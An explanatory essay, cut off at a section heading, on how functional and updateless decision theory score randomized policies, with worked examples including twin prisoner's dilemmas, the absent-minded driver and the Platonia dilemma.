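# Mixed and Randomized Policies in Functional and Updateless Decision Theory

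## What are these theories, and what is a randomized policy?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. The usual rule is to pick the option with the highest expected utility. To calculate an option's expected utility, the agent multiplies the value to it of each possible outcome (the utility) by that outcome's probability, then adds up the products.

The theories below all use that recipe but differ over which probabilities to put into it. When an agent asks how likely an outcome is "if I do this", the "if" has more than one reading, and the readings can give different probabilities when someone else has predicted the agent's choice or is making the same choice in the same way. Causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) are the established rivals in academic philosophy. Functional decision theory (FDT) and updateless decision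 theory (UDT) are newer. Their defenders hold that an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of a procedure that its copies and predictors also run. In most writing on FDT and UDT, that output is an action. The case is harder when the output is a set of probabilities and each copy draws its own action from them.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, introduce FDT with a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent faces her psychological twin. The two sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate. Each must cooperate or defect, and both know that they draw the same conclusions from the same considerations. Payoffs are in dollars, which stand directly for utility.

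| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | $1,000,000 each | Agent $0, twin $1,001,000 |
| **Agent defects** | Agent $1,001,000, twin $0 | $1,000 each |

A CDT agent considers what her own act would cause. Her act has no effect on the twin, so she holds fixed her probability p that the twin cooperates while she compares her options. Cooperating is worth $1,000,000 × p. Defecting is worth $1,001,000 × p + $1,000 × (1 − p), which simplifies to $1,000,000 × p + $1,000. Defecting is therefore worth $1,000 more for every value of p. The twin reasons the same way, so both defect and each gets $1,000.

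An EDT agent considers what her act would be evidence for. Let r be the probability that the twin does whatever she does. Cooperating is worth $1,000,000 × r, and defecting is worth $1,000 × r + $1,001,000 × (1 − r). Cooperating is better when r exceeds 0.5005, and for a twin r is close to 1. She therefore cooperates, because her cooperating would be strong evidence that the twin cooperates too.

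The FDT agent also cooperates, but for a different reason. She regards her reasoning as a single process taking place in two rooms. Both twins will do whatever it concludes, so she compares only the outcomes in which they act alike. She gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect.

EDT and FDT agents choose differently in the smoking lesion problem. In this hypothetical, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer. The EDT agent doesn't smoke, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. The FDT agent smokes, because her choice doesn't change her probability of cancer. Unlike a twin or a predictor, the lesion doesn't work out what she will decide. FDT therefore needs a notion of dependence broader than causation but narrower than correlation.

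### Subjunctive dependence

Yudkowsky and Soares explain that notion with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Someone who sees 7336 on one display can be nearly certain that the other shows the same, although neither machine affects the other. When two physical systems compute the same function, their behavior "subjunctively depends" on that function, meaning that if the function's value had been different, both displays would have been different.

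Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. Suppose a scribe copies down the result shown on a calculator in Paris. If the calculator had shown a different number, the scribe would have written that number instead. Coincidental similarity does not count. If calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the color of the one in Tokyo. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) define the relation by saying that implementations of the same function have the same results "for logical rather than causal reasons", even in counterfactual scenarios.

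When an agent makes a choice, the function is the agent's decision procedure, which takes in beliefs and goals and returns a decision. An *instance* is any occasion on which something runs this procedure. The agent deciding in her room is one instance, and the twin deciding in hers is another. A simulation on a predictor's computer would also be an instance, as would the same agent facing the same question next week. Soares and Levinstein write in the conference version of *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2017) that in the scenarios an FDT agent imagines, all instances of the function "counterfactually co-vary".

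The contrast with CDT is easiest to see in the formulas. Both use a graph whose arrows run from each variable to whatever depends on it, and an operation called *do*, due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. To apply do(Z = z), the agent sets the variable Z to the value z, recomputes everything downstream of Z, and leaves the rest of the graph alone. Write V for utility, E for expected value, x for what the agent has observed, P for her probabilities and G for her graph. A CDT agent picks the action a that maximizes

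E( V | do(Act = a), Obs = x ),

and an FDT agent picks the action a that maximizes

E( V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a) ).

In the CDT formula, the agent intervenes on Act, her own physical movement. Her twin's act does not depend on that movement, so the intervention leaves it unchanged. In the FDT formula, she intervenes on the value that the decision function returns for her inputs. Both twins' acts depend on that value, so they change together. An EDT agent conditions on her act as she would on any other piece of evidence, without intervening on anything.

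The FDT formula can require supposing that a function returns "defect" on an input for which it in fact returns "cooperate". This is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is something other than 7336, and there is no accepted theory of such suppositions. Yudkowsky and Soares call this FDT's main drawback relative to CDT. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) go further in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, saying that nobody can yet explain, even in principle, how an FDT agent would discover the graph she needs. This matters little for exact copies, because it is clear enough which acts depend on the shared function. Humans rarely meet exact copies of themselves, but MacDermott and colleagues point out that people can duplicate an AI system's source code or weights, so such systems may often face this situation.

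### Choosing a policy before the evidence comes in

The twins have nothing to observe, so for them a decision is just an act. In general, an agent may receive any of several observations before it acts. A *policy* is a rule that specifies what to do for each possible observation.

UDT dealt with policies of this sort from the start. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai 2009) describes an algorithm S that receives an input X, a string holding all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y. The algorithm models the world as a program, or as many possible programs, and finds the places where they run S on X. It estimates how each program would unfold for each possible Y, and returns the Y with the highest expected utility. It never explicitly updates its beliefs on X, so it still takes into account what happens in possible worlds that X would seem to have ruled out.

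The transparent version of Newcomb's problem shows the point of this odd restraint. An agent faces two clear boxes. The first holds $1,000. The second holds $1,000,000 if a predictor, right 99% of the time, expected the agent to leave the first box on seeing the second one full. An agent that updates on seeing a full box takes both, because the million is already there. The predictor usually predicts this, and MacDermott and colleagues put the agent's expected winnings at $11,000. An agent that follows the policy it would have committed to in advance leaves the $1,000 when the second box is full, and can expect $990,010.

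Dai's first version still had a flaw, since it chose an output for each input separately. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* gives an example. An experimenter flips a coin, shows the agent the result and offers it a choice of $10 or $20. The experimenter also simulates what the agent would have chosen had the coin landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two choices differ. An agent that decides what to do under heads separately may take the $10 if it expects its counterpart under tails to do the same. In the revised theory, UDT 1.1, the agent ranks whole maps from observations to actions. The best map here is "take $20 either way", and each instance of the agent looks up its answer in it.

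Published FDT looks more like the earlier version, since its formula selects an action for the observation at hand. But Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a formalization in which agents iterate over policies, "mappings from observations to actions". They add that this matters in certain multi-agent dilemmas, though not in any that their paper covers. Soares and Levinstein describe FDT as a generalization of Dai's theory. The two match only loosely, because Dai leans toward calculating consequences as EDT does, while FDT uses an intervention on a graph, and neither theory has a complete formal definition. MacDermott and colleagues nonetheless judge that both theories are meant to capture the same kind of dependence.

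### Deterministic policies, randomized policies and one-time mixtures

A *deterministic policy* assigns one action to each observation. MacDermott and colleagues remark that decision theorists usually restrict agents to deterministic policies, and that chance can be represented by letting the agent observe a random source before acting. The policy "cooperate on heads, defect on tails" is then deterministic, because the result of the coin flip is one of the agent's observations.

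The other way to bring in chance is to let a policy return probabilities over actions. A *randomized policy* assigns action probabilities to each observation, and the agent makes an independent draw every time it has to decide. (*Draw* will also mean the action selected on one occasion.) Game theorists call this a behavioral strategy. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define it in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* as a probability distribution over actions for each "information set", a group of decision points that the player cannot tell apart.

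In a *one-time mixture*, the agent randomly picks one deterministic policy before anything happens and follows it at every later decision. In game theory this is a mixed strategy.

*How do we remember the past in randomised strategies?* (Cristau, David and Horn, 2010) describes a small game that shows why the distinction matters. The player can stay or leave, and she observes nothing, not even whether she has moved before. Suppose she decides twice and wins only by staying the first time and leaving the second. Because both decisions look the same to her, she has just two deterministic policies, "always stay" and "always leave", and both lose. Flipping a coin beforehand to pick between them does not help, whatever the coin's bias, since she still does the same thing twice. If she instead flips a fair coin at each decision, she wins one time in four.

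| Her two actions | One-time mixture, half and half | Randomized policy, half and half |
|---|---|---|
| Stay, stay | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Stay, leave (wins) | 0 | 1/4 |
| Leave, stay | 0 | 1/4 |
| Leave, leave | 1/2 | 1/4 |

Both players stay half the time at each decision, so anyone who watched only the first decision, or only the second, could not tell them apart. The difference is that the two decisions always match under the mixture, whereas they are independent under the randomized policy.

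Doing the same thing both times can be an advantage. If that were what won the prize, the one-time mixture would always win and the randomized policy would win half the time. Cristau and colleagues construct a more complex game, against an opponent, in which a player who makes all her random draws in advance reaches her goal with probability 1, while one who can only draw afresh at each step cannot guarantee better than an even chance.

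By Kuhn's theorem, a standard result of game theory from 1953, the difference disappears for a player who remembers everything she has seen and done. Such a player can imitate a one-time mixture by letting her later probabilities depend on her earlier moves. Twins in separate rooms cannot do that, because neither knows what the other has drawn. Tewolde and colleagues note that one can model a team whose members cannot communicate as a single player with imperfect recall, and in this sense the twins are like one forgetful player who decides twice. They can use a one-time mixture only if both can read the same coin, in which case their randomness is *shared*. If each has her own coin, it is *private*. A randomized policy requires fresh private draws.

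### Same probabilities, different acts

Suppose the twins run a decision function that returns "cooperate with probability 0.9", and each has her own private source of randomness. Both cooperate with probability 0.81 and both defect with probability 0.01. In the remaining 18% of cases, one defects and gets $1,001,000 while the other cooperates and gets nothing. The FDT agent's original argument for cooperating could ignore these outcomes because the function gave both twins the same action. With private draws their actions can differ, so the agent has to consider these outcomes again.

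Yudkowsky and Soares address this in one sentence, writing that the interdependence is "weakened, but not eliminated" if the predictor's model is imperfect or the agent is nondeterministic. They return to the calculators to support this. A cosmic ray might corrupt one of the displays, but each display remains a good guide to the other.

That illustration fits error better than deliberate randomization. The calculator struck by the cosmic ray failed to do the sum, but a twin who draws "defect" has carried out her policy exactly, as has a twin who draws "cooperate". Someone who already knows the probability is 0.9 also learns nothing about one twin's act by watching the other's. This invites the objection that the dependence has no practical effect when the draws are independent.

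The idea of a function raises a further difficulty. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, an FDT agent thinks her decision function cannot give one output today and another tomorrow on the same input. If twins have the same function and the same input, but one cooperates and the other defects, it is unclear in what sense they made the same choice.

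## How is a randomized policy scored?

Twins share the same probability of cooperating even when they draw different actions. To score a randomized policy, the agent treats that probability as her choice and calculates its expected utility before either twin draws.

Yudkowsky and Soares's published formula for FDT does not quite allow randomized policies. The agent picks the action a that maximizes E( V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a) ), where a must come from a finite set. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, that set contains only "cooperate" and "defect", so the agent never considers "cooperate with probability 0.9".

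### Two ways to let chance in

One remedy is to add "randomize" to the list of actions. Soares and Levinstein do this in Random Coin, a problem they take from the philosopher Arif Ahmed. Death has predicted which city the agent will be in tomorrow, Damascus or Aleppo, and will wait for her there. She survives only if she is in the other city, and she values survival at $1,000. For $1 she can buy an indeterministic coin and use it to choose the city. Death can foresee whether she buys the coin but can only guess how it will land.

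The formula needs no change here, because "randomize" is a third member of A. If the agent's function returned "stay" or "flee", Death would be waiting in the city the agent ends up in, so each is worth $0. "Randomize" is worth ½ × $1,000 − $1 = $499. Yudkowsky and Soares also let the agent buy a random coin in a version where survival is worth $1,000,000.

The drawback is that the coin has a fixed bias. An agent who wants to consider a probability of 0.9 needs a different coin on her list. To consider every probability, she needs infinitely many coins, but the published formula assumes a finite list.

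The other remedy is to let the function return a probability. *Making equilibrium CDT into FDT in one+ easy step* describes a simple way to do this, also in a story about Death. The agent outputs a number X between 0 and 1. A separate random process then draws a number Z uniformly between 0 and 1, and the agent flees if Z is less than X. An agent who outputs 0.9 flees nine times in ten. This removes the puzzle of how the twins' shared function could give two answers to the same input. It returns the same X for both twins, and their acts differ only because each twin has her own Z.

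Other authors also let the agent choose a probability. In the absent-minded driver problem, a driver passes two intersections that look alike and cannot remember whether he has already passed one. In *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma*, Yudkowsky asks with what probability the driver should go straight on at an intersection. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) defines a policy as a probability distribution over actions. MacDermott and colleagues come close to doing this for FDT itself. They redefine FDT as an intervention on the agent's "decision rule", a variable whose value sets the probability distribution of her act, so their definition allows randomized policies.

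UDT 1.1 stops short of this. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out the theory in exact notation. The algorithm considers a set of functions f, each of which assigns one output to every possible input, and computes for each

EU(f) = Sum over E of M(f, E) × U(E).

Here E is a list of histories, one for each world-program that the algorithm cares about, and U(E) is the utility of those programs running that way. M(f, E) is the probability that they would run that way if the algorithm implemented f. Each f gives a single output for each input, so it is a deterministic policy if the outputs are actions. But outputs don't have to be actions. In one example in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the algorithm outputs a number between 0 and 1 as its forecast that the next ball from an urn will be red. An output could also be the number X, to be compared with a random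 Z.

Scoring randomized policies therefore means extending the published versions of both theories. In the FDT formula, the single action a gives way to a randomized policy π, and the agent picks the π that maximizes

E( V | do(FDT(P, G) = π) ).

The function no longer takes the observation x as an input because π already specifies what to do for each observation. Yudkowsky and Soares' preferred version of FDT uses deterministic policies, so the probabilities are an addition to that version too.

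### The general formula

Write π(a | x) for the probability that π gives to action a on observation x. Suppose that a possible world w contains n instances of the agent's procedure, the first observing x₁, the second x₂, and so on. If every instance draws independently from π, the ex ante value is

EU(π) = Sum over w of P(w) × { Sum over a₁, …, aₙ of π(a₁ | x₁) × … × π(aₙ | xₙ) × V(w, a₁, …, aₙ) }.

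For each world w, the inner sum runs over every combination of actions that the n instances might draw. Two twins with two actions each have four possible combinations. The product of the π terms is the probability of a combination, and V(w, a₁, …, aₙ) is the agent's utility if that combination occurs in w. Multiplying these two for each combination and adding up the results gives the policy's average utility in w. The outer sum weights each world's average by P(w), the probability of that world before the agent has observed anything.

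Multiplying the π terms is correct only if the draws are independent once the policy is fixed, which Cooper and colleagues explicitly assume. If the twins could read the same coin, the calculation would have to use the joint probability of their two actions instead of the product.

The formula represents subjunctive dependence by using the same π in every factor, so considering a different policy changes the action probabilities of all n instances at once. Other parties may respond differently to the agent's policy, so Cooper and colleagues use a *dependence function*, which gives another party's action probabilities for each policy the agent might adopt. For an exact copy, this function returns the agent's own probabilities.

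Sometimes the number of instances depends on which actions earlier ones drew. Cooper and colleagues handle this by following the problem from state to state. In each state, the party deciding there draws an action, which leads, perhaps with some further chance, to another state, until the problem ends. They call the sequence of states a history. A history's probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and the ex ante value is the sum over all histories of probability times the utility at the end. They require that the problem end with probability 1, whatever policies the parties use.

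In the driver's problem, for example, leaving the road at the first intersection is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. Suppose he goes straight on with probability p whenever he reaches an intersection. He then leaves at the first with probability 1 − p, leaves at the second with probability p(1 − p), and drives past both with probability p². *The Absent-Minded Driver* calculates that this policy is worth p² + 4p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 2/3. If he leaves at the first intersection, he never draws a second action, so that history contains only one action probability.

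Cooper and colleagues call their ex ante value evidential because they calculate it by conditioning on the policy. An FDT agent would instead intervene on her function's output. With exact copies, the arithmetic is the same because both operations give every copy the policy π. MacDermott and colleagues find that updateless EDT and FDT seem to disagree only on problems that philosophers doubt are well-defined, such as the smoking lesion.

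### The twin prisoner's dilemma

The twins observe nothing and there is only one world to consider, so a randomized policy is a single number p, the probability of cooperating.

| Agent's draw | Twin's draw | Probability | Payoff to agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | p² | $1,000,000 |
| Cooperate | Defect | p(1 − p) | $0 |
| Defect | Cooperate | (1 − p)p | $1,001,000 |
| Defect | Defect | (1 − p)² | $1,000 |

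Multiplying each payoff by its probability and adding up gives

EU(p) = 1,000,000p² + 1,001,000p(1 − p) + 1,000(1 − p)².

Expanding the brackets gives

EU(p) = 1,000,000p² + 1,001,000p − 1,001,000p² + 1,000 − 2,000p + 1,000p².

The p² terms add up to 1,000,000 − 1,001,000 + 1,000 = 0, and the p terms to 1,001,000 − 2,000 = 999,000. What remains is

EU(p) = 1,000 + 999,000p.

The value rises steadily with p, so p = 1 is best and the twins should cooperate with certainty. At p = 0.9, the agent's expected payoff is $900,100. At p = 0.5, a fair coin, it is $500,500. She gets the same value if she adds "flip a fair coin" to her list of actions, provided each twin flips her own coin.

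The p² terms cancel because each player's choice affects the agent's payoff separately. She gets $1,000,000 if her twin cooperates and a further $1,000 if she defects, whatever the other does. Her expected payoff is therefore $1,000,000 × p + $1,000 × (1 − p), which is the same formula rearranged. Raising p by one percentage point adds $10,000 to her expected payoff through her twin's behavior and subtracts $10 through her own.

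A CDT agent, who holds her twin's probability fixed, would count only the $10 cost and set p to 0.

### A version in which certainty is not best

Suppose the payoffs are different: a lone defector gets 5, a lone cooperator gets 0, and each twin gets 2 if both cooperate or 1 if both defect. This is still a prisoner's dilemma, because each twin does better by defecting whatever the other does. If the agent could choose only between "cooperate" and "defect" for both twins, she would choose "cooperate" and get 2.

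The four probabilities are the same as before, so

EU(p) = 2p² + 0 × p(1 − p) + 5(1 − p)p + 1 × (1 − p)²
= 2p² + 5p − 5p² + 1 − 2p + p²
= 1 + 3p − 2p².

This time the p² terms do not cancel. The slope of the curve is 3 − 4p, which is positive below p = 3/4 and negative above it, so the best policy is to cooperate with probability 3/4. Its value is 1 + 9/4 − 9/8 = 2.125.

| Agent's draw | Twin's draw | Probability at p = 3/4 | Payoff to agent | Contribution |
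|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 9/16 | 2 | 18/16 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 3/16 | 0 | 0 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 3/16 | 5 | 15/16 |
| Defect | Defect | 1/16 | 1 | 1/16 |
| **Total** | | 1 | | 34/16 = 2.125 |

The agent can gain by sometimes defecting, even though her twin then sometimes defects against her. Suppose each twin, instead of always cooperating, defects with a small probability d. The agent is the lone defector with probability d(1 − d), in which case she gets 5 instead of 2. She is the lone cooperator with the same probability, because the twins follow the same policy, and she then gets 0 instead of 2. When the twins draw different actions, she therefore averages 2.5, which is more than the 2 she gets from mutual cooperation.

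The chance that both twins defect, which leaves the agent with 1, limits how high d should be. That chance is d², which is negligible when d is small but eventually grows faster than the probabilities of the other outcomes. The policy's value is 2 + d − 2d², which is highest at d = 1/4. At that point the agent and its twin both expect 2.125 before they draw, though afterward one may have 5 and the other nothing.

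In the million-dollar game, a small chance of defecting brings the same two risks, but the lone defector gains only $1,000 over mutual cooperation, while the lone cooperator loses $1,000,000.

In the 5-2-1-0 game, an agent who adds only a fair coin to her list can also miss the benefit of randomizing. At p = 1/2 the value is 1 + 3/2 − 1/2 = 2, the same as for certain cooperation. She would conclude that randomizing gains her nothing, although every p between 1/2 and 1 is worth more than 2. This gain depends on private draws. If the twins always drew the same action, neither could be the lone defector, and certain cooperation would be best.

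### Several observations

When more than one observation is possible, the policy has a separate set of action probabilities for each one. Cooper and colleagues use a single set in their main text and cover the case of several observations in an appendix.

Return to the experimenter who offers the agent $10 or $20, and pays only if her choice matches that of a simulation shown the other side of the coin. Let the agent take the $20 with probability a on seeing heads and with probability b on seeing tails. Each of the two possible worlds contains two instances, one that sees heads and one that sees tails, and only one of them is the real agent. If each makes its own draw, both choose $20 with probability ab and both choose $10 with probability (1 − a)(1 − b). The payoff is the same in both worlds, so

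EU(a, b) = 20ab + 10(1 − a)(1 − b).

The best policy is a = b = 1, which is worth $20. But an agent who starts from "always take $10" and adjusts one probability at a time will never find it. With b = 0, the formula reduces to 10(1 − a), which falls as a rises. If the agent raises both probabilities together, keeping a = b, the value first drops from $10 to about $6.67 at a = 1/3, then climbs. An agent that can choose probabilities therefore still needs UDT 1.1's comparison of whole policies.

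### The prior over worlds

The probabilities of heads and tails made no difference in that example because the policy had the same payoff in both worlds. In general they matter, and UDT uses the prior probabilities.

*Towards a New Decision Theory* illustrates this with a problem called counterfactual mugging. An agent starts with $100, and a fair coin is flipped. If it lands heads, she is asked to hand over the $100. If it lands tails, a predictor called Omega works out whether she would have paid on heads and, if so, gives her $10,000. Dai writes the scenario as a short program and scores each output by averaging its utility in the heads world and the tails world.

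The same calculation works for an agent who pays with probability q on seeing heads. Suppose that Omega makes its prediction by running her procedure once on the input "heads", and that this simulation makes its own private draw. In the heads world she is left with $100 × (1 − q) on average. In the tails world she has $100 + $10,000 × q. Therefore

EU(q) = ½ × 100(1 − q) + ½ × (100 + 10,000q) = 100 + 4,950q.

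The best policy is to pay with certainty, which is worth $5,050. The formula has no q² term because each world contains only one instance that sees heads. An agent who updated on seeing heads would give the tails world probability 0, so her expected payoff would be 100(1 − q) and she would refuse to pay.

Dai regards the weights on the worlds as part of the agent's preferences. If what an agent wants in one world-program does not depend on what happens in another, a probability distribution over the programs and a utility function for each can represent her preferences. The general formula above has this form. If her preferences link the programs, she must assign utilities to whole lists of histories, as in McAllister's formula. She can still score a randomized policy by replacing f with π, so that M(π, E) includes the probabilities of all the draws that would produce the list E.

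## When does randomizing beat every deterministic policy?

In the 5-2-1-0 game, the twins do best if each cooperates with probability 3/4. This conflicts with an old presumption in decision theory that a rational agent never needs to randomize.

Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, discusses the presumption against randomizing using a driver who approaches a stop sign at an empty intersection. Suppose she loses 1.1 units of utility if she stops. If she drives through, she has a 0.1 probability of being seen by a patrol officer and losing 20 units to a fine, and otherwise she loses nothing. Her expected loss from driving through is therefore 2, so she should stop. If she tosses a fair coin to decide, her expected loss is halfway between 1.1 and 2, or 1.55. A biased coin would give a different weighted average of the same two numbers, and no such average is lower than 1.1.

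*On the normative status of mixed strategies* (Zollman 2020) explains that an agent who maximizes expected utility will toss a coin only between options she finds equally good, and even then she has no need to toss it. The argument assumes that the officer's presence does not depend on whether the driver tosses a coin, so it does not cover a predictor who can foresee choices but not coin tosses.

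### Where the presumption holds

The expected utility of any one-time mixture is a weighted average of the expected utilities of the deterministic policies in it, so the mixture can't do better than the best of them. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, point out that this is true even for an agent who forgets things. That is why tossing a coin in advance didn't help in the stay-or-leave game.

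Randomized policies are harder to analyze because the agent draws again at each decision. Suppose first that no observation can occur twice in the same history. The agent could then draw an action for each possible observation in advance and take that action if the observation occurs. She would use each draw at most once, so every history would be exactly as likely as if she had drawn at each decision. A full set of these draws assigns one action to each observation, which makes it a deterministic policy, so drawing the whole set in advance is a one-time mixture of deterministic policies. Some deterministic policy therefore does at least as well as the randomized one.

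Piccione and Rubinstein credit this result to John Isbell, who published it in 1957. They also prove a converse, that if an observation can recur within a single history (a condition they call absentmindedness), then for some payoffs a randomized policy beats every deterministic one.

Isbell's condition is weaker than the perfect memory that Kuhn's theorem requires. An agent can forget a lot and still gain nothing by randomizing, provided she never faces the same observation twice. For example, when the experimenter offered $10 or $20, the instance that saw heads and the instance that saw tails knew nothing of each other's draws, but the best policy was still to take the $20 with certainty.

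McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, prove a related result for agents with unlimited memory: a policy is deterministic if and only if it is the only optimal policy for some environment and goal. For these agents, a randomized policy can tie for best but can never be the only best policy. McGregor and colleagues use a version of the absent-minded driver to show that this result fails for agents with no memory.

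### The driver plans his trip

When an observation recurs, the envelopes no longer work, because the agent would open the same envelope twice and do the same thing both times, whereas fresh draws let her do different things. The formula for the ex ante value can then contain p², where p is the probability of a single action. Unlike a value that is linear in p, a value with a p² term can peak between 0 and 1.

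In Piccione and Rubinstein's original story, the absent-minded driver plans his trip home while sitting in a bar. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, the second leads home, and if he misses both he can spend the night at a motel. As before, p is the probability that he continues at each exit.

| Outcome | Payoff | Probability | At p = 2/3 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves at the first exit | 0 | 1 − p | 1/3 | 0 |
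| Leaves at the second exit (home) | 4 | p(1 − p) | 2/9 | 8/9 |
| Drives past both (motel) | 1 | p² | 4/9 | 4/9 |
| **Total** | | 1 | 1 | 4/3 |

The driver's best policy is to continue with probability p = 2/3 at each exit, which has an expected value of 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4/3. His two deterministic policies are worth 1 (always continue) and 0 (always exit), so choosing between them once at random is worth at most 1. Flipping a fair coin at each exit also beats both deterministic policies, with an expected value of 1.25.

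To get home, the driver must continue once and then exit, and no deterministic policy does that. Zollman considers this perhaps the strongest argument for randomizing he has reviewed so far, because the coin makes possible an outcome the driver could not otherwise reach. At the stop sign, the coin only mixed outcomes that were already available. How the driver should reason once he is at an exit is disputed, but the calculation from the bar is uncontroversial, and Yudkowsky writes that updateless theories use it to reach 2/3. He adds that the problem needs no outside predictor, since the driver's two decisions are correlated only because his memory is poor.

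Recurrence makes it possible for randomizing to beat every deterministic policy, but only with certain payoffs. If home is worth h, the motel is worth m, and the driver continues at each exit with probability p, his expected value is hp(1 − p) + mp². This is highest at a p below 1 only if h is more than twice m. If the motel is worth 1, the driver should randomize when home is worth 4 but drive straight to the motel when home is worth 1.5. Zollman makes home worth 3 and the motel 1, so his driver should continue with probability 3/4, for an expected value of 9/8.

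Isbell had already compared a forgetful decision maker to a team. As Piccione and Rubinstein describe his version, an organization gives instructions to agents who act on different occasions. Each intersection then has its own agent, and both agents carry the same written instructions.

### Longer histories

In the repeated version of Icard's stop sign example, the driver meets 35 signs and the wear on her car compounds, so K stops lower her utility by 1.1^K. A driver who can keep count should stop at 32 signs and drive through 3, in any order. A driver who can't remember earlier signs makes the same observation at each one, so unless she randomizes, she must stop at all of them or none.

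| Policy over 35 signs | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Never stop | 70 |
| Always stop | about 28.1 |
| Drive through each sign with probability 0.1 | about 27.4 |
| Stop at exactly 32 (requires memory) | about 27.1 |

By tossing the coin, the driver recovers most of what she loses by forgetting, though the amounts are small. The coin helps only because the wear compounds. If each stop caused a loss of 1.1 regardless of earlier stops, the total would be linear in her probability of stopping, and she should always stop.

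Icard also describes a learning problem, based on work by Martin Hellman and Thomas Cover in the 1970s. An agent watches a coin that lands heads either 99% or 90% of the time, both equally likely at the start. It can remember only its current guess. The best deterministic rule is to guess 99% until the first tails and 90% from then on. But the 99% coin will also land tails eventually, so the agent is right about 68% of the time after 100 tosses and barely more than half the time after 500.

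Suppose the agent instead goes back to guessing 99% with a probability of about 0.03 each time it sees heads while guessing 90%. After a few dozen tosses, it is right at least 77% of the time, however long the sequence. The recurring observation is "I am guessing 90% and have just seen heads". A deterministic policy makes the agent go back either every time or never, and going back occasionally works better.

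### When exactly one copy must act

Randomizing most clearly beats every deterministic policy when a task succeeds only if exactly one of n identical copies acts. The copies observe the same thing and cannot communicate. Under a deterministic policy, either all of them act or none do, so with two or more copies the task always fails.

Suppose each copy acts with probability p. The probability that a particular copy acts while the other n − 1 do not is p(1 − p)^(n−1). Any of the n copies could be the one that acts, so the chance of success is

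np(1 − p)^(n−1).

The slope of this expression is n(1 − p)^(n−2) × (1 − np), which is positive below p = 1/n and negative above it. The best policy is therefore to act with probability 1/n, which means one copy acts on average.

| Copies | Best probability of acting | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 0.444 |
| 5 | 1/5 | 0.410 |
| 10 | 1/10 | 0.387 |
| 20 | 1/20 | 0.377 |
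| 100 | 1/100 | 0.370 |

As n grows, the chance of success falls toward 1/e, or about 0.368. With 20 copies, nobody acts about 36% of the time, and two or more act about 26% of the time.

The problem goes back to the Platonia dilemma, from Hofstadter's June 1983 *Scientific American* column, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (1985). An oil trillionaire writes to twenty leading rational thinkers, offering a billion dollars to anyone who replies by telegram, provided that nobody else does. Hofstadter's players are "superrational", meaning that each expects the others to reach the same conclusion she does, because they are all reasoning correctly about the same situation. He has each player roll a twenty-sided die and reply only if one particular face comes up. Each then wins with a probability just under 2%, compared with zero if they all reply or all stay silent.

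Hofstadter also tries dice in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation pays 3, mutual defection pays 1, a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If both players cooperate with probability p, each expects 1 + 3p − p². This is highest at p = 1, so randomizing doesn't help. The 5-2-1-0 game differs only in that mutual cooperation pays 2 instead of 3. In a symmetric prisoner's dilemma, randomizing beats certain cooperation exactly when the average of the lone defector's and lone cooperator's payoffs is more than mutual cooperation pays. That average is 2.5 in both games, which is more than 2 but less than 3.

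Before writing the column, Hofstadter had put this version to twenty friends. Each friend chose a single move, which counted against all nineteen others. One of them, Chris Morgan, tossed a coin to decide. If all twenty had done the same, each would have had an expected payoff of $42.75, compared with $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected.

### Labels do better than coins

The players in the Platonia dilemma have different names, but none of them knows who else is playing, so nobody can tell whether her name comes first alphabetically. Suppose the trillionaire had numbered the letters from 1 to 20. The policy "reply if your letter is number 1" would be deterministic and would always succeed. If he had numbered them at random, then before opening her letter, each player would have had a 5% chance of winning.

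According to LessWrong, Dai noticed a coordination failure in the first version of UDT that involves labels of this kind. In Dai's example, Omega copies the agent and gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each must choose A or B. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same. There are four deterministic policies.

| Policy | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Payoff to each |
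|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | A | A | $0 |
| Always B | B | B | $0 |
| A on seeing 1, B on seeing 2 | A | B | $10 |
| B on seeing 1, A on seeing 2 | B | A | $10 |

An agent using UDT 1.1 compares all four policies and picks one of the last two. Both copies run the same code, so they break the tie the same way and follow the same row of the table. Two programs written by different people might list the policies in different orders, and could then choose different rows and fail.

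The first version of UDT, which chooses for each number separately, can fail here. Suppose copy 1 believes that if it outputs A, copy 2 will too. By symmetry, if it outputs B, copy 2 will too, so both options are worth nothing. If copy 1 instead believes that copy 2 will do the opposite, both options look worth $10, and it might as well output A. Copy 2 reasons the same way and also outputs A, so they get nothing.

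Coins are a poor substitute for the labels, as a comparison of success rates shows.

| | Without labels | With labels |
|---|---|---|
| No coin | Never | Always |
| One shared coin | Never | Always |
| Private coins | Half the time | Always |

Without labels, copies that share a coin see the same result and so act the same way. With private coins, they choose differently with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 1/2. Labels work better because they give the two copies different observations instead of the same one. By Isbell's result, randomizing then can't improve on the best deterministic policy.

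### Affine values

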